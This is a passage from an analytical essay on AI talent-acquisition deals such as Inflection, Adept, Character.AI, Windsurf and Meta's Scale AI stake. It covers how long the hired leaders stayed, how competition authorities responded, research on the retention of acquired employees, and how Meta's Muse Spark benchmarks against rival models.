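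A company could also hire the best people one by one. J. Daniel Kim, a management researcher then at the Wharton School, gives two reasons for taking on a team instead. People who have worked together are often more productive as a group, and an outsider may not be able to tell which of them did the best work. The CMA thought Microsoft had benefited from obtaining a team with shared know-how, established projects and familiar ways of working, which it could not have assembled on the open labour market.

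Hiring a whole team also gets round the protection that Peteraf described, because a scientist's colleagues come with him.

The CMA also observed that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless a capable team keeps developing it. A licence to an existing model is therefore worth much less than the people who might build the next one. The licence is also non-exclusive, so a competitor could buy one too. The deal gives the buyer exclusive access only to the team's future work, and only while the team stays.

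Windsurf gives a rough idea of how buyers value a team compared with a product and its users. OpenAI had been in talks to buy the whole company for $3 billion, as Kruppa, Mascarenhas and Woo report in *Google to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Staff, IP*. Google paid $2.4 billion for some of the staff and a licence to the technology, without acquiring the customers. So Google seems to have cared much more about the people and technology than about Windsurf's future usage data, even though coding data is among the most useful kinds. But the two prices may not cover the same things, because OpenAI might have had to offer the staff extra pay on top of its $3 billion.

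Data isn't always absent from these deals. Amazon's licence from Adept covered its datasets as well as its models, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*.

### How long the leaders stayed

The four deals had different results:

| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | How long the leaders stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection (March 2024) | $650 million | Almost the whole team | Suleyman at least two years, Simonyan at least 19 months |
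| Amazon and Adept (June 2024) | Undisclosed | About two-thirds of staff, including five co-founders | Four of the five left within 20 months |
| Google and Character.AI (August 2024) | $2.7 billion | Two co-founders and 30 of about 130 staff | Noam Shazeer about 22 months |
| Google and Windsurf (July 2025) | $2.4 billion | Two co-founders and some research staff | Varun Mohan at least four months |

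"At least" in the table means the person was still at the company at the last report, so the real stay may be much longer. For example, Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) describes Simonyan as Microsoft AI's chief scientist in November 2025.

Amazon kept Adept's founders for the shortest time. Erich Elsen left after four months, and Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye after about a year. David Luan, Adept's former chief executive, announced in February 2026 that he was leaving too, GeekWire reports. Odena and Nye now work for Meta and Elsen for Databricks, so they took what they learned at Adept and Amazon to other companies.

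Amazon still benefited from the deal. Luan's group built Nova Act, a tool for making agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. The tool's customers include Hertz. Another former Adept employee, Bryan Silverthorn, was still leading agent model training when Luan resigned. A team can apparently keep working after most of its founders leave, at least for a while.

Keeping a leader doesn't guarantee that the original plan will work, either. Microsoft hired Suleyman to run a new organisation for Copilot and its other consumer products (Microsoft, 2024). Two years later, according to GeekWire, it gave Copilot to Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, and narrowed Suleyman's job to building advanced models.

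### What Google got for $2.7 billion

The Character.AI deal is the best test of whether a company can buy a lasting advantage this way, because so much of it depended on one person. Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google in 2021 after it chose not to pursue a chatbot that he and Daniel De Freitas had championed, and the two founded Character.AI. Quartz (2026) reports that the 2024 deal gave Google non-exclusive rights to the start-up's technology and required Shazeer to return. In June 2026 he left again, this time for OpenAI.

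If the whole $2.7 billion payment was for Shazeer, Google paid about $120 million for each of the 22 months he stayed. If Google spent $10 billion a year on training compute (an invented figure), he would have had to make that compute almost 15% more productive throughout those months to repay the $2.7 billion before he left.

That calculation is too harsh on Google. The payment also brought in De Freitas, 30 other researchers and a licence, and Google can keep using any methods they developed there. Shazeer co-led Gemini, and many people credited him with helping it close the gap with ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*. Alphabet was worth more than $4 trillion when he left. If the deal raised that value by even 0.1%, it paid for itself.

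Nobody can directly measure what Shazeer had already contributed. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the Monday after he and John Jumper announced their departures, but investors' reaction to that news is weak evidence of the value of his past work.

So the deal may have been a good investment without giving Google a lasting advantage. Shazeer helped Google during an important period, but he is now taking his judgement and his knowledge of Gemini to OpenAI, where he will compete with Google.

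The structure of these deals may be partly to blame. A deal gives a start-up's researchers a reason to stay only through pay they would lose by resigning, not through money that goes to investors. It's unclear how much of his reward Shazeer still stood to lose in 2026.

His history with Google may also have mattered. Fortune (2026) reports that, before he first left, he is thought to have written an anonymous memo criticising the company as bureaucratic and slow. Someone who has already left an employer to start a company may be unusually hard to keep.

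### What competition authorities have done

The CMA decided that hiring a team with the relevant know-how can count as a merger, even if the buyer gets no other assets. Microsoft had argued that it had only made offers to individuals, some of whom turned it down. The CMA looked at the result instead, which was that Inflection's consumer AI work continued inside Microsoft.

It cleared the deal anyway in September 2024. Pi had few users in Britain, and competitors could readily copy many of the features Inflection was developing. None of the potential business customers named anything that made Inflection's models more attractive than those of established rivals. Microsoft had paid $650 million for a team whose product had no clear lead, presumably because it expected the team to do better with Microsoft's money and customers.

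US authorities have moved more slowly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly examined the Adept deal in 2024. In January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to check whether companies were using such deals to get around merger review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). In February, Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal asked the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any such deals that broke the law, singling out those by Meta, Google and Nvidia (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

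The Justice Department is investigating Nvidia's $17 billion deal with the chip start-up Groq. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired several of Groq's executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) says investigators opened the case shortly after Nvidia announced the deal in December 2025 and have since sent the company a formal request for information. Nvidia defends the deal as an example of a system that rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers.

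NAAG argues that existing US merger law can handle these cases because it already requires courts to predict future competition. That is difficult when the company being bought is a start-up, which might have become a serious rival or might have failed anyway. NAAG also accepts that these deals can help competition, for instance when the buyer provides the resources needed to bring a start-up's technology to customers.

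If authorities began treating every such deal as a merger, buyers would lose much of the speed that makes these deals attractive. They could still hire people individually but would be less likely to get a complete team.

### How many acquired employees stay

Four deals are too few to establish a pattern, but researchers have followed employees through thousands of ordinary acquisitions. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) used US census data to study about 3,700 purchases of high-tech start-ups between 1990 and 2011. He compared 230,000 acquired workers with 1.6 million people the same buyers hired directly in the same year. In his stricter comparisons, he matched the two groups by earnings, age and gender.

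By the year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired workers had left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. (The widely quoted 33% comes from an earlier version of the study, which Somers describes in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*.) The gap then narrowed, and over three years acquired workers were only about 15% more likely to leave.

Suppose a buyer pays $100 million for a team of 50, or $2 million a person. At Kim's rates, 33 remain after the first year, so the buyer has paid about $3 million for each person it kept. If they had left at the rate of ordinary hires, 44 would remain, at about $2.3 million each.

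The buyer's real loss may be greater, because the best-paid people were especially likely to leave. Among acquired workers, this pattern appeared only from the second year. Kim suggests the best-paid may have waited for a large part of their shares to vest.

Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their new employer and most acquired workers don't. To test this, he measured how entrepreneurial each company was by how often its former employees joined start-ups. Acquired workers were more likely to leave if their old company scored higher than the buyer. The same mismatch made almost no difference to ordinary hires, who presumably knew what the company was like before they joined.

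Buyers seem to get better at keeping acquired staff with practice. In badly matched purchases, the departure rate averaged around 60%, and was about 0.9 percentage points lower for each start-up the buyer had previously acquired. The published version of Kim's study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, also found a smaller gap when the founders stayed, when workers had been at the start-up longer, and when the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit.

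Kim couldn't distinguish people who resigned from people the buyer dismissed, and he didn't know what jobs they did. He excluded workers who stayed with the buyer for less than two quarters, about a tenth of the total, so his figures understate how many people a buyer loses. His main results also leave out founders and other very early employees, although he reports that including them makes little difference.

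In *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, Ng and Stuart (2022) linked two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies to more than 30 million CVs, which include job titles. They found that acquired employees left at a much higher rate than similar people hired directly by the same company in the same year. The difference was greater for senior people and those with advanced degrees, and departures were highest in critical executive, technical and sales roles.

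These findings are worrying for a company buying a team of senior researchers, but they may not apply directly to AI. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart says purchases made only for talent tend to be small and uncommon. So most of the deals in these studies had other motives as well, and the buyers may not have tried hard to keep everyone.

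In a licence-and-hire deal, each person has to accept a job offer, so they also get the choice that Kim thinks acquired workers lack. If he is right, they should be more likely to stay. Four of Adept's five co-founders still left Amazon, but founders have better alternatives than almost anyone else. These AI deals are still too few, and most are too recent, for a study on the scale of Kim's.

### Meta's deal with Scale AI

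Meta made a much bigger bet on talent after its Llama 4 models disappointed people in April 2025. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to get better benchmark scores.

That June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and the head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) reports that he kept his seat on Scale's board. He and Mark Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rival companies by offering the enormous pay packages described earlier.

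At least two of the recruited researchers went back to OpenAI within weeks. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October, and Yann LeCun, its long-serving chief AI scientist, left around the end of the year to start his own company. But by Zeki's count, three people joined Meta in 2025 for every one who left, so the new unit was not collapsing.

Scale quickly lost business. Google, reportedly its largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 but moved to stop working with it after Meta's investment. OpenAI wound down its work with Scale too. A developer's orders for data can reveal what it is trying to teach its models, and few developers want a competitor to own half of the company that fills those orders. In July, Scale laid off about 14% of its employees.

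### Whether Meta bought talent or data

The deal makes most sense as a way to hire Wang and a few colleagues. Meta could have bought data from Scale without owning a stake in the company. Meta's non-voting stake also gave it no formal power to stop Scale from selling to other customers, though many of them chose to leave.

Meta didn't rely on Scale alone for data afterwards. It used Scale's competitor Mercor until a security breach ended that work. Kahn reports that in March 2026 Meta also set up a separate engineering group to build what an internal memo called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". Weiss (2026) reports in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that some of the engineers moved into this work found the data collection mind-numbing. Meta would have had less reason to build its own operation nine months later if Scale had been supplying everything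 it needed.

Data and talent are hard to separate here, though, because Wang's expertise is in data. He had built a company that produced it for most of the leading developers, but he had never led the training of a frontier model. Meta may have wanted someone who knew which data to order and how to check it, the skill developers find harder to buy than the data.

The earlier formula for the net cost of data also works for people. Investors valued Scale at $13.8 billion in 2024, which would make a 49% stake worth about $6.8 billion. On that valuation, Meta paid an extra $7.5 billion to get Wang and his colleagues. Scale had grown by the time Meta signed, so the true premium may have been smaller. But customers left after the deal, which probably reduced the value of Meta's stake and so raised the net cost.

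### How Muse Spark compared with its rivals

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta had delayed it earlier in the year after it fell short of competitors in internal tests. These scores come from The Next Web:

| Test | Muse Spark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index (Artificial Analysis) | 52 | 57 | 57 | 53 |
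| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 89.5% | 94.3% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 42.5 | 76.5 | 76.1 | Not given |
| Understanding charts (CharXiv) | 86.4 | 80.2 | 82.8 | Not given |
| Difficult health questions (HealthBench Hard) | 42.8% | Not given | 40.1% | 14.8% |

On the puzzles and charts, Muse Spark used a mode in which several copies work on a problem in parallel.

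Meta's lead on health questions probably comes partly from data, since the company worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare the training material. Other developers can hire physicians too, so this lead may not last. The Next Web sees Meta's information about its three billion users as a stronger advantage, especially for shopping recommendations, but these benchmarks don't test that.

Meta also reported that Muse Spark could match its older model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. If so, much of the improvement came from better methods, which is what an expensive research team is hired to produce. But Maverick was a year old and had disappointed people, and other developers had also become more efficient over that year.

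Unlike the Llama models, Muse Spark was not available to download, though Meta says it hopes to open later versions. Keeping the model closed makes it harder for competitors to copy what the new team has learned, but they could still learn it by hiring team members.

Meta released an update, Muse Spark 1.1, in July. Meta says it beat Google's latest Gemini in coding and reasoning, but Weiss notes that it still trailed the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding leaderboard. Zuckerberg emphasised its low price instead.

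Meta went from an embarrassing failure to within a point of Claude on a general index in about a year, which few companies could have done by training their existing staff. But it spent $14.3 billion, on top of some of the highest pay in the industry, and still didn't have the best model. In August 2026 many observers ranked it below Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX.

Both readings are consistent with the fact that know-how goes out of date quickly. Recruits from OpenAI or Google could help Meta catch up, but their former colleagues had developed newer methods by the time Meta trained its own model.

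It's also hard to tell how much of the recovery was due to the new people. Meta had $72 billion in capital expenditures in 2025 and planned well over $100 billion for 2026. With that much compute, a cheaper team might have produced a respectable model too. But Meta already had plenty of compute when it built Llama 4, so the new team probably made a real difference.
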